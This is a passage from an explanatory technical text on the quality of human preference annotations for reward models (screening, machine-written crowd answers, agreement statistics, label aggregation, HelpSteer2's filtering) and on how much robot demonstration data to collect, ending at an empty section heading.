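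*Repeated items* show whether annotators agree with themselves. If an annotator prefers A with probability $q$ and does not remember the first showing, the chance of giving the same answer twice is $q^2+(1-q)^2$. For the half-attentive annotator above, this is 60% on a clear pair. For a fully attentive annotator on a near tie, where $q$ is 0.6, it is only 52%. Collectors should therefore repeat clear pairs, or they may dismiss careful annotators whose repeated pairs happened to be hard. They should also swap the sides the second time, because otherwise someone who always clicks left will look perfectly consistent.

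Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results a good deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), it reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes don't show that the filtered verdicts are correct. Publishers should release the discarded answers too, as BEDD does. Its public files include all responses and a list of the workers whose answers failed the organisers' standards, so users have to apply the filter themselves.

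*Timing* is easy to record and identifies people who could not have read or watched the material. The threshold should depend on the length of each item, because 40 seconds may be enough for two short answers but far too little for two long videos.

BEDD's organisers did much of their screening by reading the written reasons by hand, looking for duplicates and irrelevant text. They say this helped substantially and recommend it for future competitions. It worked because inventing a plausible reason took about as much effort as watching the videos. That assumption has become much weaker since the release of ChatGPT, which came out in the same month that BEDD's collection began.

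### Annotators who submit machine-written answers

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. This figure does not measure the share of answers that models wrote. It may also understate how many researchers received such answers, because more experienced researchers reported the problem more often, which suggests that others had missed it.

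Estimates of language model use among workers are high for tasks that involve writing. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted to using language models for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes one laboratory that saw clear signs of machine help in up to 45% of submissions. It also cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a model after being asked not to.

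Programs that complete a whole job without a person seem to be rarer, but studies disagree about how common they are. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11 to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences in quality between the human respondents on different platforms were several times more important than the automated responses. By contrast, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6 to 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

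Neither result is conclusive. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific built the detector used by Gordon and colleagues and paid for the study, and that Gordon works there. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of 124 completed by humans. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, and programs designed to avoid detection might evade it more often. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI systems can complete surveys undetected, objects that outsiders can't verify the tool because Prolific has not shared it. The tests that produced the higher figures can't identify why someone failed. Someone who fails them online may be a program, a person who pastes in a chatbot's answers, or a person who is paying less attention than people do in a laboratory.

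Researchers have been too quick to blame bots for poor responses before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that attributed poor responses to bots and so concluded that less than 3% of the responses in its sample came from humans. Later papers attributed most poor responses to people.

The MTurk result is the most worrying for anyone repeating BEDD's procedure, which used that platform. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the study had used participants with high approval ratings, and MTurk still had by far the most flagged responses. A high approval rating therefore offers limited protection on MTurk.

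#### How well detection works

The researchers who had noticed machine-written answers most often identified them by writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from machine-assisted ones in this setting, because detectors do much worse on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects. False alarms can harm honest workers, since 39% of the researchers rejected the suspect submissions and the same share blocked the workers.

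Precautions against cheating with language models mostly make it less convenient. Among those who took precautions, 68% warned workers not to use the models, and about a third disabled copying and pasting. Warnings may even give some workers the idea. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that AI agents now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, so attention checks do not help much either.

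If a worker only chooses between A and B, a text detector has no writing to analyse. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for information in a worker's choices that a language model could not have supplied. The collector has a language model label the items, then selects only those it gave the same label, say A. Among these items, a worker's score is how often they agree with other workers on the same item, minus how often their answer matches other workers' answers to different items.

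Suppose people choose A on 70% of these items. A worker who copies the model always answers A, so they match a colleague 70% of the time whether the two answers are for the same item or different ones, and their score is zero. A careful worker also chooses A 70% of the time, but tends to choose B on the same items as others do. This worker might agree with a colleague on 82% of shared items, compared with $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time when the items differ, for a score of $82-58=24$ points.

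The method needs several workers per item and a model whose answers resemble those of the model the cheaters use. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated cheaters who copied a model or answered at random on some or all items. Their assumptions did not hold for more elaborate cheating, in which a worker forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer. An honest worker whose preferences match the model's answers would also score badly, so a low score justifies a closer look but does not prove cheating.

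A clear policy on annotators' use of outside tools is easier to enforce than a vague one. The annotation guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, explicitly covered the use of language models and web search. Allowing these tools can make sense for checking facts, but a comparison meant to record a person's taste fails to do so if a model makes the choice. To check that annotators watched a video, collectors can ask about details only a viewer would know, such as what the losing player did last.

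### Position, length and formatting

Even honest, attentive annotators are influenced by how the material is presented. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment with five versions of a form for labelling the same kind of posts. The share labelled as offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share labelled as hate speech from 27% to 34%. Models trained on labels from different versions also differed in accuracy by two or three percentage points. The order of items matters too, because earlier items can shift the next judgement towards or away from them, and because annotators tire during a session. Giving each annotator the items in a different random order keeps these effects from always falling on the same items.

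*Position bias* is a tendency to prefer one side of the screen. Suppose judges prefer agent A 60% of the time on its merits, but click left without thinking in one comparison out of ten. If A is always on the left, it wins $0.9\times0.6+0.1=64\%$ of the time. If a program assigns the sides at random, it wins $0.9\times0.6+0.05=59\%$. Random assignment turns the bias into a little noise that favours neither agent, though it slightly understates A's lead.

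Collectors can measure position bias by counting how often the left side wins. BEDD records the side of every choice and has 1,914 decisive answers. If sides are assigned at random and judges have no position bias, the left player's share of wins should fall within about 2.2 percentage points of 50% about 95% of the time. A larger gap would point to position bias or to a program that did not place the players at random.

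Longer answers and tidily formatted ones also tend to win comparisons, and Lambert lists both traits among the habits that models pick up from preference data. He adds *prefix bias*, in which the opening words of an answer have too much influence on the choice. The size of these effects depends on the annotators and the material, so a figure from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

Researchers can test for length bias by padding one answer with sentences that add nothing and checking whether it wins more often. This is better than counting how often the longer answer wins, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader wanted. Formatting is easier to isolate. One group of annotators sees the answers with their headings and bullet points, and another sees the same words as plain text. If an answer wins 62% of the time in the first group and 54% in the second, formatting accounts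 for about eight points. With 1,000 judgements in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.4 points, so detecting smaller effects would take more judgements.

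## Measuring and handling disagreement between annotators

Screening removes careless annotators, and randomizing which side each attempt appears on evens out position bias. Two careful annotators can still watch the same two attempts at building a village house and prefer different ones. Researchers need to know how often this happens and why before they can decide what to do about it.

### Agreement beyond chance

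The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 75% of pairs, but they would agree on some even if neither had looked at the attempts. The first annotator chooses A 60% of the time and the second 55%. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose A on $0.60\times0.55=33\%$ of pairs and both choose B on $0.40\times0.45=18\%$, which makes 51% in total. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the annotators got from this chance level towards full agreement:

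$$\kappa=\frac{0.75-0.51}{1-0.51}\approx 0.49.$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items deserve the same answer. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for harm. Both call 90 of them safe and 2 harmful, and each calls 4 answers harmful that the other calls safe. They agree on 92% of answers, but they would agree on 89% by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotators, and values from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

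On a graded scale, plain kappa counts a disagreement between scores of 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 0 and 4. *Weighted kappa* corrects this by giving each disagreement a penalty, usually the square of the difference, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. When more people label each item, or when different people label different items, researchers can use *Krippendorff's alpha*. Like kappa, it compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but the chance level is based on everyone's scores pooled together. This makes alpha sensitive to differences in how strictly annotators score. If one annotator gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, weighted kappa is 0 but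 alpha is close to −1. By convention, an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions.

### Why annotators disagree

A split vote on two village houses could have several causes:

- **Slips.** A judge clicks the wrong button or misses the trampled wheat.
- **Unclear instructions.** BEDD's waterfall form told judges to look for a snowball that the players had no reason to throw.
- **Close calls.** The houses are about equally good, so each choice is nearly a coin toss.
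- **Different values.** One judge cares most about matching the village, another about leaving it undamaged.
- **No settled view.** A judge who has no real opinion makes one up on the spot, and may make up a different one next time.

A three-to-two vote doesn't show whether annotators have different values or whether some of them slipped or guessed. Asking the same annotators again helps, because those with different values should repeat their answers, while those who slipped or guessed often won't. Researchers can also change the question or ask annotators for their reasons.

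#### Changing the question

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 students label the same data in two ways. The data were 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, each with two possible answers. The students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two answers and said how much better the preferred one was. Two students labelled each item.

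Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons, so the comparisons were no more consistent here. The students also disagreed about different items in each format. If a gap of three or more points counts as serious disagreement, the two sets of disputed items had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format, and that task design matters more than the individual item.

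That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. Two unrelated sets of about this size would overlap by roughly 0.11, so some items do seem to have been harder than others. More importantly, no student did the same format twice, so the changes could come from the format or from students changing their minds. The choice implied by a student's ratings matched that student's own comparison on 60% of items, about as often as two different students' comparisons matched each other (59%). The instructions probably also contributed to the disagreement, because "quality" was deliberately left undefined.

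#### Looking for people who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for similar items that the same person had scored differently. In PRISM, people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored their answers. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

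Many of these items were not similar enough to support the charge of inconsistency. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 of those had answers from the same model. In the 71 pairs with different answers, someone had scored the two answers differently, which is what PRISM asked people to do. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, which doesn't match the main count of 683. Most of the extra pairs are probably different answers to one prompt.

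The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and PluriHarms acknowledges that four of those pairs differ in meaning. In one pair, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks which personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The published percentages imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the person rated the more harmful request as more harmful. A later analysis in the same paper counts these cases as consistent.

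The remaining inconsistencies are less striking, but some are hard to explain away. In each of the 44 strictest PRISM cases, the same person scored the same answer from the same model 15 to 90 points apart. One person gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers don't report how many identical repeats people scored alike, so the rate of inconsistency can't be calculated from these cases. For the three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

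Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people who had no real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. They based this partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They did not ask the annotators, so these causes are a reasonable hypothesis.

Their claim that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts also needs correcting. It uses a different measure of consistency, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within one type of harm with how much they vary across random prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones can look inconsistent on this measure. According to the appendix, verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) when the researchers used only the more consistent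 half of the annotators, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The published figure appears to add the two counts.

#### Asking experts for their reasons

Experts do not always agree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers then interviewed them.

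The *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 count as poor agreement. The psychiatrists agreed least on whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. On this quality, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 and averaged 2.1, while another averaged 3.8.

The interviews show that this gap came from different standards, not from mistakes or guessing. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

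Jafari and colleagues conclude that discussion could not settle such differences unless someone gave up their clinical philosophy. This may be too pessimistic, because the scoring guide requires a "clear role statement" but does not specify whether a referral to a professional counts as one. A separate factual question, such as whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, would probably have produced near-perfect agreement. The psychiatrists could then have disagreed openly about how much the statement matters.

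Some of the researchers' conclusions also don't follow from their statistics. Alpha for this quality was −0.203, which they take to mean that one psychiatrist scored high when others scored low. A difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. They add that the strict psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the lenient one gave a 4, but the strict one gave a 2 in 92% of all cases. They also infer from average harm scores above 4.7 that this psychiatrist saw the most potential harm. In their scoring guide, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so these scores should mean the opposite.

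The study still provides good evidence that trained people can apply different standards to the same answer. It can't show how much of the total disagreement comes from those different standards, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once. It also can't separate the effect of a school of thought from one person's habits, because only one psychiatrist represented each approach.

### Combining the answers

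*Majority vote* works well when each item has a correct answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of three annotators is right 78% of the time, and that of five is right 84% of the time. Voting doesn't help when an unclear instruction misleads everyone in the same way. It also gives a three-to-two vote and a unanimous vote the same label.

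The *Dawid–Skene method*, which two statisticians published in 1979, gives more weight to reliable annotators without needing to know the correct answers. It has four steps:

1. For each item, treat the share of votes for an answer as the probability that it is correct.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each answer is, and how often each annotator says A when the correct answer is A and when it is B.
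3. Recalculate the probabilities for each item, using these estimates of the annotators' reliability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of an answer is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the chance that each annotator would say what they said if it were correct. Suppose A and B are equally common. One annotator is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others are right 60% of the time and choose B. Then

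$$P(A)=\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4\times0.4+0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=\frac{0.144}{0.180}=80\%.$$

Majority vote would have chosen B.

The method assumes that every item has one correct answer. When annotators have different values, it can wrongly rate a minority as bad annotators. If 70% of annotators like short answers and 30% like thorough ones, the 30% will seem to make many errors, and the method will give them less influence than a simple vote would.

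Another option is to *drop contested items*, which raises agreement almost by definition. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed items with a gap of three or more points, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70 for ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. They take this as a sign that the remaining data is of high quality. But if two people rated answers from 1 to 5 at random, the same rule would raise their kappa from 0 to 0.5. It would remove 24% of their items, compared with about 10% of the students' ratings, so the share of items removed is more informative here than the final kappa. Dropping items also leaves a reward model without examples of contested cases, though it will still have to score them.

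*Keeping every label* avoids this. If three of five annotators prefer A, researchers can train the reward model to predict a 60% chance that A is preferred, instead of treating A as correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score should then exceed B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. With the majority label alone, training would keep pushing the scores further apart.

The share of votes doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A 95% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 10% of the time. A wins 61% of the votes overall, just as it would if every annotator chose it 61% of the time. Modelling groups separately can distinguish these cases if the dataset records which annotator gave each label. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite 2024 work by Poddar and colleagues in which reward models that inferred hidden differences between users did 10 to 25% better than existing approaches. Jafari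 and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin.

Training a separate model for each group of annotators takes more data, because each model uses only its own group's annotations. Somebody also has to decide which model each person should get. A crisis line can choose experts who share its approach, but the developers of a general chatbot may not know whether a user is in danger. If annotators contradict themselves at random, a model trained for each annotator will mostly fit that person's mistakes.

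### Filtering in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is NVIDIA's dataset of ratings for training reward models. About 1,000 annotators rated answers on five qualities, each from 0 to 4, with three people rating each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. NVIDIA kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. It then dropped answers whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, along with the other answer to the same prompt. This last step removed about 10% of the data. The whole process excluded about half of all annotations.

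The dataset's makers measured agreement with weighted kappa, weighting each disagreement by the squared difference between the ratings. They avoided Krippendorff's alpha because there were many annotators, who rarely rated the same items, although alpha can handle missing ratings.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early data | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
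| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the last filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Agreement figures for coherence are low partly because of the statistic used. Nearly all answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so there was little variation for annotators to agree about.

NVIDIA's later dataset HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) applies the same kind of filter to comparisons. Up to five annotators judge each pair, and NVIDIA keeps the three judgements that agree most and drops pairs on which annotators disagree widely.

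#### What agreement after filtering can show

High agreement between annotators can't by itself show that labels are good if the researcher kept only answers that agree. Suppose five people answer each yes/no question by tossing a coin, without reading it. At least three of them must give the same answer, so always keeping three matching answers produces a dataset with perfect agreement.

The effect is weaker on a graded scale because three of five people may not choose the same score. If all five choose from 0 to 4 at random, three or more give the same score on only 29% of items. However, weighted kappa gives partial credit for close scores, so the closest three scores would still produce a kappa of about 0.82. HelpSteer2's rule has a smaller effect because it adds two people only when the first three are far apart. Under this rule, random scores would produce a kappa of about 0.67, not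 far below the published 0.706.

Other figures suggest that the annotators weren't guessing. Each answer had 3.41 annotators on average, so only about 20% of answers needed the two extra people. With random scores, 48% would have needed them, or roughly a third if the guesses leaned towards high scores as the real ones did. Agreement on verbosity also rose, from 0.342 to 0.536. Selection can hardly explain this rise if the makers chose the closest three by their helpfulness scores, as the rest of the procedure suggests, because verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness.

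The makers also clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. At least two people reviewed each annotation, in addition to automatic checks. These steps did not depend on selecting similar scores. The makers also removed annotators they did not trust or who regularly disagreed with others, but removing those who disagreed is another way of raising agreement by selection.

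The most independent check in HelpSteer2 was to train reward models and test them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should give the better of two answers a higher score. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, while the same base model trained on the first HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer, scored 66.1%. But the two datasets also have different prompts and answers, so the gain can't be credited to filtering alone. On an optional group of older test sets, the model trained on HelpSteer2 scored slightly lower, at 66.5% against 67.7%.

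A direct check would be to ask new annotators to rate a random sample of the finished data and to keep all their answers. In the coin-tossing example, a new annotator would agree with the final labels only half the time.

### Noise or information?

Reward modelling usually treats disagreement as noise around a shared preference. This helps when the cause is a slip or a close call, since random errors tend to cancel out with more annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a stronger version of the argument, that researchers can already account for almost any pattern of disagreement by adding separate parameters for each annotator and item. They reply that different causes need different remedies. A better noise model can't recover a preference that someone never had, and an unclear instruction needs rewriting. They add that errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. In PluriHarms,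 the less consistent annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure of inconsistency can also count careful distinctions between requests as inconsistency.

Some researchers treat disagreement as information, because a dataset that keeps only one winner can lose good answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia which of three answers to a prompt were acceptable. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and at least two answers had majority support on 85 of the prompts (79%). The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

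The 79% figure is weak evidence of different values, though. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. A reward model scores every answer, so it can give two good answers almost equal scores. The harm occurs earlier, when people filling in a form have to choose between them. The participants' written reasons are better evidence than the percentage, because they can show that people had coherent grounds for accepting different answers.

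The psychiatrists provide a better argument for this side. If one expert gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is 3, a score that neither would defend. Adding more experts would only make that average more precise. One of the psychiatrists said that "there's no blood test for a good response". The best counterargument is that people can explain almost any score afterwards, so a coherent interview doesn't prove that a standard guided the ratings. A real standard should lead the same person to the same judgement again, but neither the Malaysian participants nor the psychiatrists rated anything twice.

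Showing annotators some items twice would often show, at little cost, whether a minority answer reflects a view or noise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Researchers should keep a minority answer as a view if the annotator gives it again and can explain it, but they have good reason to treat it as noise if it changes.

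Until such tests become common, the safest policy is to publish every label with an anonymous annotator ID. Users can then take a majority vote, apply Dawid–Skene or drop contested items themselves. If a dataset has only the final labels, they cannot undo whichever of these methods produced them. BEDD releases even its rejected answers, but it appears to have only one valid judgement for each pair of videos, so users cannot tell how many of its 1,135 draws a second judge would also have called a draw.

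## Deciding how much data to collect

BEDD has between 85 and 97 hours of demonstrations for each of its four tasks. Another project might need far more or far less. The usual way to find out is to draw a *data-size curve*, which shows how performance changes as a system trains on more data of the same kind.

### Reading a data-size curve

Researchers train the same system several times, for example on 10%, 25%, 50% and all of the data, and test each version in the same way. Each smaller set should be contained in the larger ones, so that differences in the results come from the added data rather than from a different random sample. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) does this with human video for training robots. An unrepresentative first 10% can still distort the results at every size, so repeating the process with the data in a different random order helps.

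If performance is still improving at 100%, more of the same data will probably help. To estimate how much, researchers often fit a *power law*, in which the error falls as $n^{-b}$ when the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. If $b$ is 0.3, halving the error requires multiplying the data by

$$2^{1/0.3}\approx 10.$$

For BEDD's village house task, that would mean about 7,800 recordings instead of 778. Each doubling removes 19% of the remaining error but requires twice as many new recordings as the one before.

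Small changes in the exponent make a big difference to such forecasts. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a robot model on up to a million demonstrations before training it on four target tasks. Its average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. They fitted an exponent of 0.08, which implies that halving the error would take about 5,800 times the data. But their fit includes a fourth point for a model without pre-training, and because a power law can't include zero, they used the number of demonstrations from the later training stage for that point. The other three points alone give an exponent of about 0.10, which implies a factor of about 1,000. Neither factor is usable as a forecast, but either would be a good reason to look for improvements other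 than more data.

A fitted curve can also miss an error floor, which is error that no amount of data will remove. The floor might come from a gripper that slips, or from something visible to the demonstrators but not to the cameras. The table compares error rates, in percent, for a pure power law with an exponent of 0.3 and a curve that falls faster but levels off at 10%.

| Demonstrations | Power law | Curve with a floor |
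|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 200 | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| 400 | 26.4 | 25.0 |
| 800 | 21.4 | 20.6 |
| 1,600 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 10.9 |

With 100 test attempts per point, the margin of error is seven to ten percentage points, so the first five rows aren't enough to tell these curves apart. At 100,000 demonstrations, though, one curve gives twice the error rate of the other. It's reasonable to use a fitted curve to decide whether to double the dataset again, but not to plan a dataset 60 times as large.

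How much data seems worth collecting depends on the test. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of egocentric video, which shows people's hands at work from their own point of view. They then trained each model on 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks. With one model design, success in the scene used for the demonstrations stayed between 87% and 89% regardless of the amount of video, and a model trained without any video reached 88%. With unfamiliar backgrounds and table surfaces, success rose from 49% to 73% as the amount of video increased. A team that tested only in the familiar scene would have concluded that the video was useless.

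Ma and colleagues describe their results as a scaling law in which each tenfold increase in video adds a fixed number of percentage points to the success rate. The law must eventually fail, because success can't exceed 100%. With their other design, success in unfamiliar scenes was 58% at 10,000 hours and grew by about 16 points per tenfold increase, so it would pass 100% at around four million hours. They also used larger training batches for the larger collections, because models trained on little video stopped improving early. Some of the gain may come from more training rather than more video.

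Other studies of human video plot prediction error instead of success. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that error in predicting robot actions falls steadily between 100 and 5,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026) reports an almost perfect fit between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, but the curve is fitted to only five points and measures how well the model predicts human hand movements. The robomimic experiments showed that prediction error can be a poor guide to success. In EgoScale, however, the robot's task completion also rose from 0.30 to 0.71 over the same range, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), though how far the trend extends is an open question.

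### Hours, episodes and frames

Each of these units can make a dataset look larger than it is. BEDD's cave episodes are much shorter than its house episodes, so a count of episodes overstates the cave data. Its frames include long runs that are nearly identical, since the view barely changes in a twentieth of a second. Hours are a fairer measure of the work involved, but time a player spends standing still counts the same as time spent placing a roof.

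Ma and colleagues started with 104,289 hours of video and kept 50,000 after removing idle stretches, hidden hands and badly tracked movements. They also showed that labels can make the same amount of video much more useful. In one experiment, they trained two models on the same 1,000 hours. One learned only to predict the video, and the other also learned to predict the hand movements in about half of it. After the same number of training steps, the first succeeded in 13% of attempts in unfamiliar scenes and the second in 35%.

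Repairing data sometimes takes less work than collecting more. Ma and colleagues combined 1,000 hours of video from four sources that recorded hand positions in different coordinate systems. Converting the positions to one system raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 43% to 52%. Elsewhere, they measured a gain of 16 points for each tenfold increase in video. At that rate, a 9-point gain would have required nearly four times as much video.

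A useful count measures how many different things the data contain. Zhou and colleagues, who found a lot of repetition in public robot datasets, count tasks, defining each as a combination of an action and an object. For BEDD's houses, the equivalent would be to count villages, village styles and contractors as well as hours.

### Variety against repetition

Lin and colleagues directly tested the value of varied data in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They took a handheld gripper to 32 places, used a different object in each, and recorded up to 120 demonstrations per place of two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They then trained policies on data from different numbers of places, using different fractions of the demonstrations, and tested them in eight new places with new objects.

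Performance kept improving with more places but soon levelled off with more demonstrations in each. With 8, 16 and 32 places, it levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, or 400, 800 and 1,600 in total. The researchers used the same approach for two new tasks and reached success rates of 87.5% for folding towels and 90% for unplugging a charger.

A formula from survey statistics suggests why repetition loses its value. If $m$ observations from the same place have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry as much information about an average as

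$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 demonstrations are worth 8.5 independent ones, 120 are worth 9.3, and no number is worth more than 10. Training a policy isn't the same as estimating an average, but the same thing happens: after a while, another demonstration in the same kitchen mostly repeats what the others contain.

Collecting varied demonstrations takes more time than repeating similar ones, so the number of demonstrations alone doesn't show how long a dataset took to collect. Suppose it takes an hour to set up in each new place and a minute to record a demonstration. Recording 1,600 demonstrations then takes 59 hours in 32 places but only 35 hours in eight. Based on Lin and colleagues' results, however, 20 of those 35 hours would add almost nothing, because performance with eight places levels off at 400 demonstrations.

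Lin and colleagues also used their fitted curve to predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 places to reach a score of 0.99, 37 times as many as they had. They judged their six data points too few to estimate a minimum loss, so their formula assumes that the loss can approach zero. If the gripper alone caused a loss of 2%, no number of places would be enough to reach 0.99.

Later work on larger datasets mostly supports collecting varied data. Shi and colleagues took three samples of equal size from AgiBot World, a collection of over a million robot demonstrations. Pre-training on a sample from a tenth of the settings led to an average score of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the tenth of tasks most relevant to the test and 0.46 for a tenth of the episodes from every task. The sample covering every task gave the best result even though only 59% of its episodes involved the skills in the test,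 against 71% in the sample of relevant tasks. A team therefore shouldn't limit its pre-training data to demonstrations that resemble the final task.

Ma and colleagues compared two ways of growing a collection of human video from 100 to 5,000 hours. In one, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours. In the other, even the smallest set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. Performance rose more steeply with the first, so they recommend increasing variety and hours together.

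However, both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper curve must start lower. At 100 hours, its data covered only 62 tasks. If the fitted lines meet at 5,000 hours, the set covering every task was about eight points better at 100 hours in unfamiliar scenes. It is therefore better to spread even a small collection as widely as possible than to start narrow to get a steeper curve.

Some variety in demonstrations doesn't help. Shi and colleagues point out that two operators may move a robot along the same path at different speeds, so the same camera image leads to different recorded actions. They trained a model to predict the typical speed in each situation and stretched or shortened the recorded movements to match. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same score as with 2.5 times as much pre-training data. They kept differences in path, since going left or right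 around an obstacle can be a real choice.

The amount of robot data needed also depends on what the model has already learned. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a model pre-trained on 5,000 hours of human video scored 42% in unfamiliar scenes with 25 robot demonstrations per task. A model pre-trained on only 500 hours scored 38%, even with 50 demonstrations per task. Old rules about how many demonstrations to collect may therefore recommend more than a newer model needs.

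### How many written answers a language model needs

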